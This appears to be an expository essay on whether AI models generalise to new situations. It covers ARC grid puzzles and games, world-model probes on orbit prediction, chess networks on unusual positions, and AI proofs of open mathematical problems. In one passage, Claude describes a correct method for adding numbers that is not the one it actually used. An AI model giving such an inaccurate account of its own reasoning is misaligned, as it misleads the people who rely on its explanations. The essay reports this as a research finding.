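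Models may also lack a stable internal representation of some relations. Stevenson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which "antonym" was represented consistently across contexts but "previous" and "next" were not. This would explain why a model that can name the letter after k in the English alphabet can make mistakes in a new alphabet.

### Coloured grids

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC to test how well a solver handles puzzles it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The example below is invented and much simpler than most ARC puzzles.

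| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue bar of 5 cells on the left, red bar of 2 on the right | Blue bar only |
| Example 2 | Green bar of 4 cells on the left, yellow bar of 3 on the right | Green bar only |
| Test | Red bar of 2 cells on the left, blue bar of 6 on the right | ? |

The rule could be "keep the longest bar", which leaves the blue one, or "keep the bar on the left", which leaves the red one. Both fit the examples. Puzzle designers try to choose examples that exclude such alternatives, but they can exclude only those they think of.

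The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, use this format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports, from a study of human solvers, that people with no training can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. According to Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, each puzzle has its own rule, but every concept needed for the test puzzles also appears in the public training puzzles. In the terms of the first section, the puzzles are mostly new combinations of known parts.

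### Writing a program or drawing the answer

A solver can approach a grid puzzle by induction or transduction. Induction means stating a rule, usually as a computer program, and running it on the test grid. Transduction means producing the output grid without stating a rule. Unlike transduction, induction has a built-in check, because the solver can run a candidate program on the examples and discard it if it gets one wrong.

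*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, an extreme case of induction that contains no neural network. It generates many short programs, keeps the ones that describe the examples most compactly, varies them and repeats, which produces a rule that anyone can read. Simple pattern detectors guide where it searches first. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each.

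Vakde's solver is close to pure transduction. It is a small transformer with no prior training. It trains for an hour and a half on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including those it must solve, and then writes out the missing grids. Each puzzle has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the weights. Any rule the solver has found is stored somewhere in those numbers, in a form nobody can read. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

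Comparing these two scores isn't fair, since the solvers differ in much more than their approach. Case and Danger provide a better comparison by combining AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either alone, so each must solve some puzzles that the other misses. Programs would presumably do better when a puzzle requires exact counting or many steps in a row, and networks when a pattern is easy to see but hard to define, such as a shape that looks roughly like a cross. We can't tell from the combined score whether the puzzles divide this way.

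### Right answers from the wrong rule

If the longest bar in the test grid had also been on the left, both rules would have given the right answer, and the score would not have shown which one the solver used. Musker and colleagues faced this problem in their simpler puzzles. In one, "square" stands for C C C, "rectangle" for c c c and "circle" for C C, and the solver has to complete "oval". The solver is meant to notice that a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval a stretched circle, but can also get the answer, c c, from the letters alone.

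They therefore designed a version in which the symbols alone reveal little about the answer. "Torso" stands for V, "shirt" for V#V, "pants" for H#H, "glove" for X#X, "foot" for Z and "head" for M. The solver has to complete "hat", and the answer is M#M because a hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have to guess which of four incomplete pairs to complete, and would be right only a quarter of the time.

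Shortcuts can also mislead researchers who look inside a model. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used passages from the sermons of Augustine that mirror each other in form and meaning, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". The task was to rank passages by how well they paralleled a given one, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of small Llama models scored 0.93, while the same models scored less than 0.2 when asked in words. The classifier may have relied on how close together the passages were, rather than on parallels the models recognised but couldn't express. Parallel passages usually stand close together, and a classifier given only the distance between passages scored 0.98.

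The researchers shuffled the passages before asking the models in words, so distance was no longer a clue. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 0.9, so they must have relied on the passages themselves. They also scored about 0.82 at matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, where the small Llama models scored 0.35 by either method. Many of the wrong choices resembled the original story on the surface, so surface likeness alone would not have been enough.

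We can ask the model which rule it used, but its explanation may not describe what it did, even if the explanation is correct. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4's correct answers usually came with accurate explanations, which is mildly reassuring. But when Claude explained how it adds 36 and 59, it described a correct method that was not the one it had used.

A program that the solver writes and runs is better evidence of rule-following than an explanation, because the program produces the answer. It meets Hahn and Chater's standard for following a rule, that a representation of the rule must cause the behaviour. But the rule may still not be the intended one. In the example above, a program that keeps the left-hand bar passes every check and fails only when a new grid puts the longest bar on the right.

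### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, continually presents new grids of this kind. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player sees the grid and a list of permitted actions but is not told the rules or the goal. A player with a wrong idea of how the game works soon makes a wrong prediction and can then correct the idea. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means the model was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level.

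ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, announced the results of its 2026 contests on December 4. The table gives the latest scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Test | Solver | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
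|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 contest | Winning entry | 24.03% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 contest | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 contest | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier version of Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules. It invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves, and it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This combines two of the accounts in the first section, because the model states rules that apply to any position and uses them as a world model to predict the result of each action.

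### Where the progress came from

Scores may have risen because models reason at greater length, because they search for rules and test them, or because they have trained on similar puzzles. The first explanation can be checked with GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize ran that model with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
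| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 percentage points in the standard setup. It also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. When the model's earlier reasoning was preserved, extra effort made no difference. This may be because the model in the standard setup has to spend much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where preserving and condensing its reasoning tripled its score. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

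Searching for rules and testing them can help just as much. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a system called Schema around existing models without changing their weights. The model first chooses which parts of the grid to treat as objects and how to describe their state. It then writes the game's mechanics as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, revises it if necessary, and runs it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. For the Schema score, the researchers used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but that can explain only part of so large a gap.

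The results with Schema show that GPT-5.6 Sol could already find the rules of most of these games when prompted to write them down and test them. Its low score without Schema therefore understated what it could work out. GPT-4's score on the shuffled alphabet without code also understated what that model could work out.

Better setups explain only part of the improvement, because newer models also improved without them. In ARC Prize's own tests, the best score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. It reached 62.7% in September and 81.2% by December, when the standard setup still discarded the model's earlier reasoning. These gains must come mostly from changes in how companies train their models. ARC Prize points out that nobody can memorise the games in the hidden test set. But developers can train models on other games of the same kind, and we cannot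 tell from a hidden test set how much of the improvement comes from this.

Training on similar puzzles matters for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small has no general knowledge of the world to draw on, but it scored higher than the 2025 winner did on a different set of puzzles. Faisal attributes the 2026 results in general to symbolic reasoning and to further training, during the test, on each puzzle's examples. No published breakdown shows how much each contributed to the 2026 winner's 91.25%.

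The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are as new to people as they were in 2025, but they have become less new to AI systems because developers have had another year to build similar puzzles for training. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, whose tasks will require solvers to invent ideas instead of applying known ones.

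## Orbits and chess: whether a good predictor can handle a changed world

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote down how each game worked and used its notes to plan. Most networks write nothing down, so researchers need other ways to find out whether they contain a world model that also works for questions outside their training. Accurate prediction does not guarantee such a model. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also covers tides and cannonballs.

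### From positions to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler did, can also answer Newton's questions about the forces behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated each planet's last position.

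They then fine-tuned the network to give the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance r between the planet and its sun:

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The network was given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the rest poorly. A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems. The training data included two force values from every system in the test, and the masses within a system never change, so the network mainly had to learn how force varies with distance. Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. From five samples of the network's answers, it produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

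Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for a formula returns one even when the numbers follow no simple pattern. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned network lacked the right law, but weaker evidence that it had a different wrong law for each sample.

The comparison system received the true masses, positions and velocities, and answered each question from the two most similar training cases. The formula search recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples. The system relied only on similar cases, so the task didn't require a stored rule, but it did require a way of describing situations so that those with similar descriptions have similar forces. The transformer either lacked this or failed to use it.

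Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each prompt listed a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but did not say that the force values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so the models may have resembled Gick and Holyoak's students, who remembered the fortress story but did not think of using it. The test covered only five solar systems.

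### The inductive bias probe

Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out more than forces, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test called the inductive bias probe. Any small set of examples fits many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to continue the examples in one way rather than another. A learner with the right world model should continue them in ways that depend only on the true state of the world.

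Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers trained networks to predict the next step, then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, tested it on new ones, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

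One measure is how often the copies give the same answer to two sequences that end in the same state. A network could score perfectly on this by giving every sequence the same answer, so the other measure is how often the copies give different answers to sequences that end in different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although every step it predicted was legal.

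Orbits have no short list of possible states, so the researchers compared the network with an ideal learner that knew the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tiles. The networks saw only lists of moves, never a board, and after training their first choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got tiles wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. In the probe, too, they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Training had only required legal moves, so it did little to make the networks distinguish such boards. The researchers compare this shortcut,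 which works for predicting legal moves but fails when a task depends on the tiles themselves, to the bag of heuristics in arithmetic.

The Othello scores also raise doubts about the probe.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different board, different answer | Accuracy on which colour has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

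Training on Othello did not improve either probe score and considerably lowered one, yet the trained network was much better at learning a new task that depended on the board. Vafa and colleagues argue that models with better probe scores adapt better to new tasks, and report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three such tasks. But they omit the signs of these correlations, which are negative when recalculated from the published scores. An Othello network with a low probe score could still have learned something useful about the board.

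### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning a network to test what it knows can destroy the knowledge researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The deeper layers had changed drastically. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, three of which contain only a mass.

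Internò and colleagues propose leaving the network unchanged and fitting only a linear readout, which estimates a physical quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. With this method they recovered the inverse-square law of gravity under conditions outside the training range. Across their tests, which also included simulated gases and stars, the readout's correlation with the true values could exceed 0.90, while methods that adapt the network could reduce it to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Their networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, but gave accurate values for its energy after fine-tuning, presumably because they learned those values in the process.

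A readout shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues make this objection to such methods in general, and it is especially serious for orbits. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that represents a planet's last two positions and its next one therefore also contains the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This is true even if the network made its forecast by continuing an ellipse.

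Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore began as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute an inverse-square force without the distance. But the forecasts from Vafa and colleagues' network were almost perfect, so its later layers must have located the planets much more precisely than these lists did, and the bins are probably only part of the explanation.

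Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with exact coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The transformer then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, but with only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Their test was easier than the original, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. They also chose the short history because they already knew that Newton's law requires only the recent past.

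Whatever its cause, the failure matters to anyone who wants to fine-tune a predictor for a new purpose, because the forces come out wrong. But it is much weaker as evidence about what the original training produced.

### Chess positions that training left out

Testing a chess model needs no fine-tuning of this kind, because researchers can change the position and ask for a move as usual. Conventional engines such as Stockfish choose moves by search: they play out many possible continuations and evaluate the results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to estimate Stockfish's evaluation of each move from the board alone. Their largest network has 270 million weights and does no explicit search, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Nearly every game soon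 reaches a position that is not in the training data, so the network can't have memorised its moves, though most of those positions still look like ordinary chess.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used stranger positions. They trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move, after removing about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In the removed positions, a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. These positions are therefore new combinations of familiar pieces. An extreme set, made for the experiment, had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king. The network could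 output any of 1,968 moves, whether or not they were legal in the position.

| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Familiar: puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| New: puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| New: extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| New: bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
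| New: Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| New: other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| New: many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network almost always made legal moves, even on boards that no real game would produce. Its few illegal moves in the new puzzles all involved moving a pinned piece, which must stay where it is because it shields its own king. In these cases the network applied the general rule for the piece correctly but missed an exception that depends on the rest of the board. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

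### Why first-choice rates are hard to compare

Matching Stockfish's first choice is a much stricter test than making a legal move, and how strict it is varies from one set of positions to another. Even a newer version of Stockfish with a deeper search matched the original Stockfish training labels on only 63 of 100 familiar positions, so the network's 56% looks rather good.

The number of good moves also matters. Each puzzle has only one, so a competent player should find the same move as Stockfish. At the start of a game many moves are about equally good, so a move that differs from Stockfish's top choice may be no worse. The top-ten rate can overstate skill there, because a starting position allows at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that only about 12 of them are serious candidates. A random choice among 12 moves would match Stockfish's top choice 8% of the time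 and fall within its top ten up to 83% of the time. The network's 23% is therefore clearly better than chance, but its 89% is weak evidence of skill. For the positions with extra pieces, the top-ten rate covers only 543 of the 1,000 boards, since the rest had too few legal moves.

White is so far ahead in the extreme set that many moves may win, so the 2% doesn't mean that the other 98% of moves were bad. But the network did about as well as random guessing would. White has a great many legal moves on these boards, and with 60, for instance, a random guess would match Stockfish's top move 1.7% of the time and fall in its top ten 17% of the time. The network still followed the rules of chess on these boards but apparently had little ability to choose good moves.

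### Chess960 and a changed goal

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. The rest of the game is nearly the same as standard chess. A player who understands why an opening move is good should adapt it to the new arrangement, but the network mostly didn't. It moved one of the same two pawns two squares forward in 72% of the 959 starting positions, whereas Stockfish's two most common opening moves made up 31% of its choices. This looks like a habit carried over from standard chess, as we would expect on a retrieval account.

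In whole games, the result depends on the opponent. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% of the points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the opening can't explain the drop. But on Lichess, the network's rating was about 1,550 in both variants. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well from any position, while people also rely on remembered patterns and play worse when these no longer apply. However, the two Lichess ratings come from different groups of opponents. The network faced people in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones.

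They also entered the network in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last against five weak engines, winning 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. The network's only input was the board, so it had no information about Black's new goal. Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so the network could have won some of these games by playing as it would in standard chess.

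### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

A network without an explicit search could still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but they studied only the part of the network that suggests moves. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares matter at each of its 15 layers.

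They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate from h4. A shallow rule of thumb would reject the knight move because it loses a piece, and the move makes sense only to a player who has seen the rook move that follows.

To test whether the network uses the rook move, the researchers replaced its activity on one square, at one layer, with its activity on a slightly changed board where the solution fails. In the middle layers, doing this on the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) would, on average, reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The most sensitive unrelated square would reduce it only to about 37%. In later layers, the square of the first move (g6) mattered most, as if the information had moved there from the square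 of the second move.

Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it. Attention heads are the units transformers use to pass information between positions, and this one often linked the two squares. The researchers set the strength of this single link, one number out of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%, and much more than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

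A simple classifier could also predict the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show this information affects the move the network chooses now. This is closer to simulated deliberation than anything in the orbit experiments. However, Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that call for look-ahead, and they do not claim the network uses it everywhere.

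They had followed only one line of play, and real deliberation would compare several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disturbing the square of a later move in one solution often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests it weighs both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The strength of the effect depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and proposed testing the same mechanism under slightly different rules, which would help settle the matter. There is similar evidence of learned planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

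### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even when a network does look ahead, that may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the same Leela network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. Some of these puzzles had a checkmate two moves away.

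Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and got similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead still worked. But the network now favoured a different kind of move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers gave more weight to keeping the king safe and avoiding threats. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously dropped. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised its success rate only from 88.6% to 92.4%, because it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

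Caution is a sensible habit in most games, and Sandmann and colleagues think these rare positions probably never came up in training. They also checked what the network would have learned from such positions. Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search, and that search put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the training goal was right. But a heuristic from familiar positions overrode a correct calculation in an unfamiliar one. If the same happens in other networks, a network that answers a new case wrongly may still have worked out the right answer.

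### What explicit search adds

Ruoss and colleagues had several engines play each other with and without search, which shows how strong the networks are alone. The table's second column gives the rating when the network chooses a move directly. In the third, the network evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. In the last, the engine uses the network to guide 400 simulated continuations.

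| Engine | Names a move | Evaluates each move | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Their own network scored 2299 in this tournament. With search, Leela's rating was 440 points higher than its better result without search, and a player with that lead should score about 93% of the available game points. So any look-ahead the network has learned is a limited substitute for search. It has to finish within a fixed number of layers, while a search can continue for as long as a difficult position requires. Combining the network with search resembles Klein's account of fire commanders, who recognize a situation, think of an action and test it by imagining how it would play out, except that the engine compares many options.

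With enough search, Leela also recovered the solutions that Sandmann and colleagues found its network had dropped, although it needed more search than if the final layer had kept them. Stockfish can start from any arrangement of pieces because it calculates from the rules and the current position, but someone still has to program the right rules. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, since it aims for checkmate and White has no king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version with the new goal built in.

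## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

In the chess experiments, Stockfish supplied a move for every training position, so the networks always had answers to imitate. An open mathematical problem has no known answer, so a model that solves one can't have retrieved the whole solution, though it may have retrieved many of the parts. AI models solved many such problems in 2026, including some that specialists had worked on for years. The solutions could have come from new ideas, from new combinations of known ideas, or from making a great many attempts and keeping only the correct ones.

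A problem is open when nobody has published a solution, but a model may still have seen unpublished work on it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the model had access to such research, it already had part of the answer. This is less of a concern for the Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model also proved, because a leading human team had only a weaker result.

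### What the Unique Games Conjecture states

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each choose a number from 0 to 4, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 4. Ben's number must be Ann's plus 1, Cara's must be Ben's plus 2, and Ann's must be Cara's plus 1. Each condition is "unique" because either person's number determines the other's. At most two of the conditions can hold, because all three together would require Ann's number to equal itself plus 4.

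When all the conditions in a large set can hold together, finding the numbers is easy. You can pick a number for Ann, work out everyone else's from it, and try another if that fails. The problem gets hard when a few conditions are wrong, because nobody knows which ones, and a wrong condition makes every number that depends on it wrong.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns sets of conditions where either some choice of numbers satisfies at least 99% of the conditions or no choice satisfies more than 1%. According to the conjecture, telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0, as long as there are enough numbers to choose from. With only five numbers, random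 choices satisfy a fifth of the conditions on average, so the 1% case can't occur.

The conjecture has consequences for problems such as dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite teams. The standard fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible result, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that the conjecture sets the same kind of limit for a range of optimisation problems.

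### Why an expert called the construction new

OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, in a collection of 722 papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, attributes the papers to an unreleased internal model.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians translate a problem they already know to be hard into the new one. In this field, the translation usually replaces each choice with a long codeword and adds a test that reads only a few places in the codeword, with some random noise. The best-known code, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the choice. If the choice is a number from 0 to 4, there are 2⁵ = 32 such questions. The short code records the answers to only some of these questions.

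Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper the night it was released and sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is neither the long code nor the short code and has a strange recursive construction. She had expected a proof to use the half-space code, which she considers more natural, and still thinks such a proof may exist.

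Few people are better placed to recognise a borrowed code, so her judgement is strong evidence that this part of the proof is new. But it was a first impression of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood the proofs yet. She also complained that the paper mentions a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies. The code may well be new even if much of the surrounding argument is not.

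A human team also came up with a new error-correcting code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper proving a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. They used the new code in their proof, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), and Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. The rumours came before the paper, so the model probably didn't get its code from it. However, looking for a better code was evidently a familiar strategy, which the model could have learned from earlier papers.

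### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. About 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Huxiu reports that OpenAI repaired 14 papers the day after the release.

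Lean checks the theorem as its author formally stated it. People still have to check that this statement matches the paper's claim, which is harder for some theorems than for others. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, traces the theory to work by Yang and Mills in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and had calculated with it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined.

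A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

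They also found that the construction relies on earlier work that the proof does not properly credit. In the Unique Games proof, by contrast, the central construction surprised the expert. Missing credit makes novelty harder to judge, because the proof looks more original than it is to anyone who doesn't already know the earlier work. For this reason, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which gives AI systems problems with unpublished human solutions, has referees score attribution separately from correctness.

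### New ideas and new combinations

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Erdős expected a regular grid to be best, with the number of such pairs growing only slightly faster than the number of points (Hulick, *How AI solved an open math problem*). The model found an arrangement where the number of pairs grows faster still. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

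The model's result combined existing ideas in a new way. Hulick calls it "a breakthrough for math, but not really for AI", which seems too dismissive, because people had missed the connection between those ideas for 80 years. Once mathematicians had seen which ideas to use, they improved the result substantially within weeks. Gick and Holyoak's students likewise found it much harder to think of the fortress story than to use it. A model has an advantage in finding such connections, since it has read papers from both branches and few mathematicians have.

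Whether something counts as a new idea or a new combination also depends on how finely we divide the parts. Recursion is an old technique, so someone could describe even the Unique Games code as a combination. A more informative test is whether people who knew the parts had tried hard to solve the problem and failed. Specialists had spent years on some of these problems, so the objection that AI mostly solves problems few people have worked on doesn't apply to all of them. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that OpenAI's August results included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

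Aaronson's list of results from October also includes a surprising new way to multiply matrices. It takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^2.373 for the earlier approach, and uses a completely different method. Another paper on the list answers a question that he and a colleague posed in 2007. Most experts expected the opposite answer, so a model that repeated their opinion would have tried to prove something false.

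### Many attempts and a reliable check

OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, to produce the Navier–Stokes proof, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. OpenAI has also published walkthroughs of the model's reasoning for the August results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). A walkthrough can explain how a successful argument developed, but it may leave out failed attempts.

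Large numbers of attempts can make rare successes likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
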